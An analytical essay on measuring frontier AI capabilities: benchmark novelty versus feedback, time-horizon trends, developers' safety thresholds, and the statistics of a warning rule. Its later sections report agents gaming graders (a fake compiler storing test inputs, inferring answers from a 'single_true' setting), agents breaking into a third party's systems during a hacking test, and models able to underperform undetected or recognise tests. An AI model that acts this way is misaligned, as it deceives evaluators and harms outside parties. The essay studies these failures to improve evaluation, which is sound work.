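METR has started to measure some of that work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the length of computer-checkable tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

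Two of the new tasks depend on judgment. In one, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers score. In the other, models rate philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at rating the arguments.

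The designs have improved, however. METR describes models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". Clearing the bar without producing anything useful is odd, so the bar may be lower than what METR would need for its own work. It is also impossible to calculate a doubling time from verbal grades like these. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

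METR has seen the same unevenness when testing models before release. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered most.

By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks, but probably still unable to fully automate AI research. The main test behind that judgment was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's code is on GitHub, so the test is only partly novel. METR was measuring whether models could do research and wasn't trying to test them without familiar material.

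### Novelty or missing feedback?

The weaker results on judgment could mean that models struggle with new problems, or that they struggle when they get no feedback. Newsroom America's account favors the second explanation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take a long time to confirm.

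Sorting some of the results by novelty and ease of checking also points that way:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| More familiar | Fixing bugs in public projects: very high scores | Rating philosophical arguments: worse than people |
| More novel | Unknown games and new proofs: perfect scores on the games with a good harness, and some famous problems solved | Designing evaluations: borderline at best |

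Asking models to design an evaluation can't show whether they struggle because the task is novel or because they get no score while they work, since a design has to be new to be worth having and the model gets no score along the way. Rating philosophical arguments is more informative, because models have read a great deal of philosophy and only have to judge an argument, not invent one. If they still do worse than people, familiarity with the material wasn't enough. This is only one task, though, and a model's ratings may differ from people's partly because philosophers themselves disagree about what makes an argument good.

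The comparison between unknown games and familiar arguments is also far from a controlled experiment. But if feedback matters more than novelty, a test made of novel puzzles with checkable answers could be a poor guide to open-ended research. The regression would need a third score, H, for tasks that are hard to check:

Y = a + bF + cN + dH

If the researcher left H out and the novel tasks were harder to check than the familiar ones, the researcher would mistakenly attribute an effect of missing feedback to N. Including H fixes this but adds another correlated score, so the researcher would need even more models.

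### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. Most jobs aren't like that. METR's original time-horizon research found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its follow-up work found that performance "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

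*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (a 2026 summary of the research) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for reasons that included poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions.

A drop like this doesn't necessarily make a benchmark a bad predictor. Suppose three models pass the tests on 80%, 60% and 40% of tasks, and reviewers reject half of each model's passing work. The usable shares are 40%, 30% and 20%. The benchmark overstates what every model can do, but someone who knows about the halving can forecast the usable share exactly from the score. The benchmark fails as a predictor only if the rejection rate differs between models in a way that can't be predicted from its scores. The novel-score claim would then hold only if N explained some of that difference.

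Reviewers' decisions would make a reasonable Y for the fair test, because they come from people rather than the benchmark's own grader. They would still provide little evidence about longer projects, where an agent has to decide what to build.

### The tasks that OpenAI's staff hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to a real-world outcome. It estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks from the company's own staff without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

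| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 (%) | Success in October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

The type of work mattered even more than the seven months of progress. In the same report, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Neither novelty nor missing feedback obviously explains this difference. Code that runs models is fairly easy to test for speed and correct output, while monitoring can require judgment about whether a strange result matters. Agents may have done worse on the coding tasks because those tasks involve more of OpenAI's private systems, or because they are longer.

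Tight budgets probably don't explain the failures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers were spending $23,000 a day on coding agents.

The success rates also depend on which tasks staff give to agents. They understate progress if staff assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if staff learn which tasks to keep for themselves. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

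### How benchmarks moved over the same months

The two time bands allow a rough comparison with METR's pace. If we place them at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and fit METR's curve, the time horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. By this estimate, the horizon for staff tasks grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a factor of 3.8.

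So progress on real tasks may have been slower, but the estimate is fragile. The March horizon lies outside the range of the data, and changing one March figure from 23% to 25% lengthens the doubling time to almost seven months.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games with unknown rules, rose much faster, from near zero in March to near-perfect in September with the fuller setup. Anyone using this test to forecast success on OpenAI's staff tasks would probably have expected a much larger rise than 23% to 46%. Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, and a researcher with enough past data could learn to correct for this. But novelty alone clearly doesn't ensure that benchmark scores rise in line with success at real work.

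In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues more broadly against forecasting from benchmarks. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated that OpenAI's agents could reach 80% success only on staff tasks of about 12 minutes. The internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

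Much of the factor of 33 could come from how the two organizations measure human time. METR's task times are meant to reflect how long a new hire or freelancer would take, and METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than such newcomers on METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates are for staff who know the company's systems, adjusting for a similar difference would reduce the factor to between about 2 and 7.

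Naam also lists the objection that some staff tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them as written, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then be very short, even if it were good at all the tasks that were possible.

Growth rates in time horizons can be compared more safely than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Naam's finding that internal progress was slower is therefore more worrying for benchmark-based forecasts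 than the factor of 33. However, the finding is weak evidence about novelty because Naam did not compare familiar benchmarks with novel ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI, an outcome that matters directly for safety. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research.

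Anthropic gave METR extensive evidence, including data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI sped up staff work, and interviews. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it disclosed which ones depended on redacted evidence. METR also cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

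Outsiders can mainly see a benchmark trend. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the published measure is AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. METR's reasons for attributing the continued fast pace mainly to AI are also redacted.

AECI can't serve as the outcome in a fair test of whether novel-task scores predict autonomous work better than familiar-task scores, because it is built from benchmark scores. A researcher who used it would only be using some benchmarks to predict others. The redacted evidence may include better outcomes, but outsiders can't use it to compare the two kinds of scores.

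The visible trend also depends on a small number of models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with different selections of models and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fit quite well. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump and no other change in pace.

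Cotra estimates what a doubling of progress would imply for the people doing the research:

1. Capability depends on computing power and on better methods. If better methods alone account for the faster progress, they have to be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in methods, or about 4 to 9 times.
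3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor. Cotra's very rough estimate is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. This is a rough check on the benchmark trend, because the staff's impressions don't come from test scores. But the calculation depends on several guesses, and people may misjudge their own speedup.

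METR had criticized Anthropic for relying on similar evidence in an earlier report, which argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. In its review, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and to Anthropic counting a missing answer as a "no". It cited its past research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in key areas.

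Measuring this correctly is important because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic has said that it may reach the threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. On the public evidence, the decision about whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards depends largely on an index of benchmark scores, without a separate check on how much novel tasks contribute to the index.

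### Has anyone run the fair test?

None of these studies compared how well novel-task and familiar-task scores predict autonomous work. OpenAI has a useful outcome to predict but did not publish matched familiar and novel scores. METR's open-ended tasks are themselves tests, and its published measure for Anthropic is an index of tests, so neither measures autonomous work outside of testing. Someone may have made the comparison elsewhere or inside a company, but this evidence can't show whether novel-task scores are the better predictor.

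A company could run at least a small version of this comparison now. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). A company with a similar collection could sort the benchmarks by how likely their answers were to be in the training data, and match them for difficulty and grading. It could then compare each model's scores with how often that model completed staff tasks alone.

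If the company has too few models to compare, it could also compare types of work. OpenAI's 79% and 25% success rates show how much results can differ within one company in one month. Reviewers who didn't know the results could rate each type of task for novelty, difficulty and how easily an agent can check its progress. If agents failed more often on novel work even when difficulty and ease of checking were similar, that would be evidence that novelty matters outside tests. The company would still need several models to find out whether a benchmark of novel tasks could have predicted the failures.

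## Could the gap serve as a warning in practice, and when would it fail?

AI companies already use unseen tasks when they judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. None of the three largest Western developers appears to have set a threshold for the gap, although OpenAI has come close to measuring it for hacking. A workable warning would have to rely mainly on the score on novel tasks, and it could still give false alarms or miss dangerous capabilities.

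### OpenAI's tests, from SWE-bench to its own bugs

In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench to help track Model Autonomy, a risk category in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Completing software tasks independently was a key part of the category's "Medium" level, although OpenAI cautioned that the benchmark covered only a small part of that level. The 2025 version of the framework no longer has this category. It tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the last of which is closest to Model Autonomy.

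Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five tests of self-improvement, two of which use internal company material. In one, the model must find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days. In the other, it writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. The other three tests involve training a small language model, improving an existing one and entering machine-learning competitions, and they mostly use public material.

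OpenAI expects the debugging test to be "an early bellwether" of research ability, because debugging requires a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of the 41 bugs, and OpenAI judged this below its indicative threshold for the "High" level. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. If the threshold is close to 78%, the test result can't establish whether the model is above or below it. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI kept the bugs and their fixes out of its own training data.

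That was in September 2026. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had not, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess the High level from "additional informational assessments", so some results count toward the decision and others are only background. A private test had come near its threshold one model before OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, as one would hope of an early signal, but this is a single case.

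### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is about replacing people, so no test score can directly show whether a model has reached it. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Private tests contribute to such judgments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal sets of AI research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey. Readers of the public report therefore can't tell how novel the test tasks were or how much they affected the conclusion.

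Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also put less emphasis on pass-or-fail judgments about whether a model has an ability and more on regular reports about overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because of uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not because of a higher score on any of those tests.

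Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels for machine-learning research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added lower "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. One tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to avoid oversight and understand its own circumstances. The tracked levels serve as an early warning, but they concern a model's abilities rather than the difference between its scores on familiar and novel tasks.

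### The nearest thing to a published gap

OpenAI has published results for a familiar and a novel version of the same kind of task. ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to build a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, which the company built from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores on both:

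| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ExploitBench | 78.5 | 100 |
| Newer flaws | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| Raw gap (points) | 67.0 | 61.0 |

Much of the gap may come from the scoring. On the original benchmark, a model gets five attempts at each flaw, with full credit if any attempt takes full control of the program and partial credit for intermediate steps. The newer test measures how often the model takes full control. If Astra does so in 39% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five would succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because a model that fails on a hard flaw once will often fail on it again. Still, the 61-point gap clearly doesn't measure how much Astra depends on recall.

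The gap would also have been a poor warning, because it narrowed by only 6 points from one model to the next while the novel score more than tripled. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based this rating on public and private tests and on work supervised by its own experts. During the test on newer flaws, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It can't have read about them in its training data, so they are stronger evidence of ability on novel tasks than either score.

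### An illustrative warning rule

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, not any company's practice:

1. Pair 200 novel tasks with 200 familiar ones of the same type, length and grading method, spread over many software projects.
2. Run every model in one harness, with the same tools, no internet access and a fixed budget per attempt.
3. Calculate the familiar score, the novel score and the gap, each with a 95% interval.
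4. Before testing, choose the novel score at which the ability would call for stronger safeguards. Suppose this is 60%.
5. Raise an alert if the novel score could plausibly reach that level before the next round of tests.

The last step needs to allow for sampling error and for progress between rounds. With 200 tasks, sampling error is about 7 points. If recent models have gained about 8 points between rounds, the alert should go off at 45% (60 − 7 − 8). The alert would trigger a closer investigation, with larger budgets and outside experts, and perhaps temporary restrictions on the model, but it wouldn't be a finding that the model is dangerous.

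Choosing the 60% threshold is the hardest part. Ideally, the developer would base it on how scores on novel tasks relate to what models do outside tests, but nobody has published that relationship. OpenAI faces the same problem with its newer biology tests, which use unpublished laboratory results. It surveyed 14 outside experts before choosing thresholds for three of these tests, and still calls the thresholds preliminary. The right threshold also depends on the danger. An attacker who can try many targets needs only an occasional success, so 60% would be far too high for a test like the one with newer V8 flaws. The developer would also need a separate alarm for familiar skills, which can do serious harm on their own.

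### Why a narrowing gap shouldn't set off the alarm

Suppose the rule produces these results for two invented models, C and D:

| Model | Familiar (%) | Novel (%) | Gap (points) | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 85 | 30 | 55 | No |
| C, retrained without leaked answers | 35 | 30 | 5 | No |
| D | 95 | 50 | 45 | Yes |

As with the invented model A, removing leaked answers narrows C's gap without making C any better at novel tasks, so an alarm triggered by the narrowing would be false. Worse, a developer could prevent such an alarm by training on the familiar test, which raises the familiar score and widens the gap. The novel score is harder to manipulate this way, as long as the tasks stay secret.

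The gap is still worth calculating because it shows how far to trust the familiar score. A sudden change in the gap is also a reason to investigate. For example, if the novel tasks leaked, the novel score would jump toward the familiar one, and the team would need to replace those tasks before interpreting the new score.

### How precisely could anyone measure the gap?

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks and 276 private ones from startups. If a model's chance of success is p₁ on n₁ public tasks and p₂ on n₂ private tasks, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

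1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With both chances near 50%, the margin of error is 6.9 points. The private set contributes most of the error because it is smaller. A measured gap of 10 points would therefore mean a true difference of roughly 3 to 17 points, before any correction for difficulty or grading.

This calculation treats every task as independent, but the public tasks come from only 11 projects and the private ones from 18. A model that struggles with one task in a project often struggles with the others, so a second task from the same project adds less information than one from a new project. The usual correction multiplies each set's variance by:

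1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of tasks per project, about 66 in the public set and 15 in the private one. ρ measures how similar the results are within a project. It is 0 if the project makes no difference and 1 if a model always either passes all of a project's tasks or fails all of them.

| ρ | Margin of error on the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 | 13.6 |
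| 0.2 | 17.9 |

A ρ of 0.1 means that success rates vary between projects with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which is plausible given how widely Deng and colleagues' results varied between the public projects. At that value, the 731 public tasks carry about as much information as 97 independent ones, and the 276 private tasks about as much as 113. Adding more tasks from the same 11 public projects would add little information. The wider margins apply to conclusions about software in general, rather than about these particular projects.

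Matching can recover some precision, because a familiar task and its equally hard novel partner tend to have the same result. If results within pairs have a correlation of 0.3, the illustrative rule's 200 pairs give a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 10 for unmatched tasks. A 5-point margin would take about 540 pairs. Running each task several times reduces the noise between attempts, but it doesn't make up for having too few tasks.

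OpenAI's SRE-Bench results show how the number of tasks can mislead. In this test, a model has to work out how compiled programs function without seeing their source code. The 262 compiled programs are versions of only 19 privately developed ones.

### False alarms

An alarm based on the novel score goes off too easily if something other than general ability, such as training on similar tasks, raises that score. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, the security company Armadin said its agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, through extra training and human expertise. Its co-founder, David Slater, said that benchmarks still tested only the most basic abilities and were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

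Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the training covered. Practice on staged hacking puzzles may not help against a company's live network, but practice on realistic networks would give the model the skill the test is meant to detect. The usual remedy is a second novel test with a very different design, though someone then has to build and maintain both. If the score rises only on the first test, narrow practice is the more likely explanation. Evaluators can also grade how original the model's method is, separately from how well it works. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in an exploratory biology test called EUREKA-Bench. However, judging originality is slower and more subjective than checking an answer.

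Agents can also raise their scores by satisfying the grader without doing the work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked three types of query separately, and the hidden tests combined them.

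Agents got nearly perfect scores on the visible tests, but Claude Code's scores on the hidden ones were 43 to 48 points lower. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply stored the visible tests' inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking, but some of it may be poor work, because an agent can build features honestly and still fail to make them fit together. The 90th-percentile gap also grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. A longer novel test, which ought to be a better test of autonomy, could therefore be easier to cheat on.

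Hidden tests are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of work to build. SpecBench has an average of 93 per task, plus a complete reference program that passes them all. Having a second AI inspect each success takes less work. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, OpenAI counts an attack only if an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. This catches shortcuts that would cause false alarms, but it can also hide a danger, because a model gets no credit for breaking in through a different real flaw.

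Small clues in the test environment can have a similar effect. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, each question had exactly one correct candidate out of five, and the model wasn't supposed to know this. Some versions of Astra worked it out from a setting whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by reading records of the models' work, and retired the test partly because of it. Reading those records takes a lot of staff time, and retiring a test breaks the series of scores that a warning rule needs.

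Some cheating is itself a safety concern. Earlier in 2026, agents taking ExploitGym broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. A score inflated by such an attempt would be weak evidence of ability on the assigned tasks, but the attempt itself would be alarming.

Finally, a novel task may be easier than it looks. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. The warning was still justified, because Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Without that second run, the first result would have overstated Astra's demonstrated ability. Evaluators can guard against this by having experts check the target before the test and repeat any important success under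 real conditions, but this takes scarce specialists and more computing time.

### Missed dangers

Broken graders can keep a model's score on novel tasks below the alert level indefinitely. OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken. If 30% of the novel tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 70%, so an alert set at 75% would never trigger. The illustrative rule's alert at 45% would trigger only once the model solved 64% of the sound tasks (0.45 / 0.7).

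OpenAI found such a ceiling in the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, another test of finding browser flaws. The grader couldn't reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI added an AI agent that reviews each attempt and checks whether repairing the relevant code stops the attack. The company also dropped an older self-improvement test after finding that some of its problems couldn't be solved under test conditions. Audits like these take expert time, and changing a grader means that old scores can't be compared directly with new ones.

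Weak elicitation is harder to notice, because a failed attempt looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the setup held it back. Refusals are one cause. On a set of 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.44%, but 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for questions that the model refused to answer. Criminals may find a way around refusals, so the higher figure better reflects what the model knows. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse, but this requires them to make and secure a second, more dangerous copy of the model. Fixing other kinds of weak elicitation requires skilled people to improve the tools and instructions, and nobody can be sure when they have done enough.

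Budgets matter in a similar way. Astra first succeeded at the browser attack after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after 24 would have recorded a failure. OpenAI gave Astra the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents, which would be extremely expensive to do for hundreds of tasks. A team could instead run every task on a modest budget and a small random sample on a very large one, to see whether scores are still rising. But with 20 tasks in the sample, the margin of error would be as much as 22 percentage points. OpenAI also plots some scores against the amount of text the model produced, which shows whether more effort would probably have helped.

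Any score can also mislead because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use, or may underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without detection. This doesn't show that it underperforms without being told to, but it weakens any argument that relies on low scores. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did.

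A model that held back on every task would score low on both familiar and novel ones, perhaps with no gap. A model that held back only on novel tasks would score high on familiar tasks and low on novel ones, as would a model that relies on memory. Evaluators can't tell these last two models apart by the gap, so a large gap doesn't prove that a model is safe.

Developers have proposed more realistic tests, closer monitoring, checks by outside evaluators and comparisons with how models behave in ordinary work. OpenAI has used more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff to simulate how Astra would behave in use. It also wants ways to check a model beyond reading its written reasoning. Realistic tests cost more and can involve private data, and evaluators need deeper access to the model, which creates security risks. None of these methods can yet guarantee that a model with a low score isn't deliberately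 underperforming.

### Why ruling a danger out takes more

One good piece of evidence can be enough to raise an alert. In August 2026, after new internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", though it did not yet claim that the model had them. The company confirmed the rating on September 1, after more tests. Acting early meant delaying parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI also warned that the stronger safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending networks.

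Ruling the ability out would have required showing that the model lacked it under every realistic combination of tools, budget and attempts, which a run of failures can't easily do. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges, and the model solved none of the seven hardest. Even if those seven were a random sample of similar challenges, a model that could solve 35% of them would still fail all seven about one time in 20 (0.65⁷). To rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, Irregular would need about 300 failures and no successes.

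The failures also came from one particular setup. Irregular gave the agents no public internet access and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. When OpenAI's own experts allowed web access and very long runs, Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Someone with only Irregular's results might have ruled out an ability that the model had already shown in OpenAI's tests.

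An evaluator who wants to use an alarm to rule out danger has to know how often it misses dangerous models. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that the alarm flags 90 of them and mistakenly flags 180 of the other 900. Only a third of the flagged models are dangerous (90 of 270), which is acceptable if the next step is more testing. Of the 730 unflagged models, only 10 are dangerous, or 1.4%. But if weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance causes the alarm to miss half the dangerous models, 50 of the 770 unflagged models are dangerous, or 6.5%. The miss rate is very hard to measure because nobody has found the missed cases.

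The gap is also harder to use as a warning when models score near a test's ceiling, because the test can't show whether a new model is slightly better than its predecessor or far better. *wunan's Shortform* discusses the objection that an Anthropic system card described all of its AI research tests as close to saturation and offered very little evidence against a dramatic speedup in research.

A developer can then appeal to other evidence, but that evidence has to cover every way the danger could arise. In its May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. One weakness in the argument was that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work, and a low score on a test of full automation would not have ruled that out.
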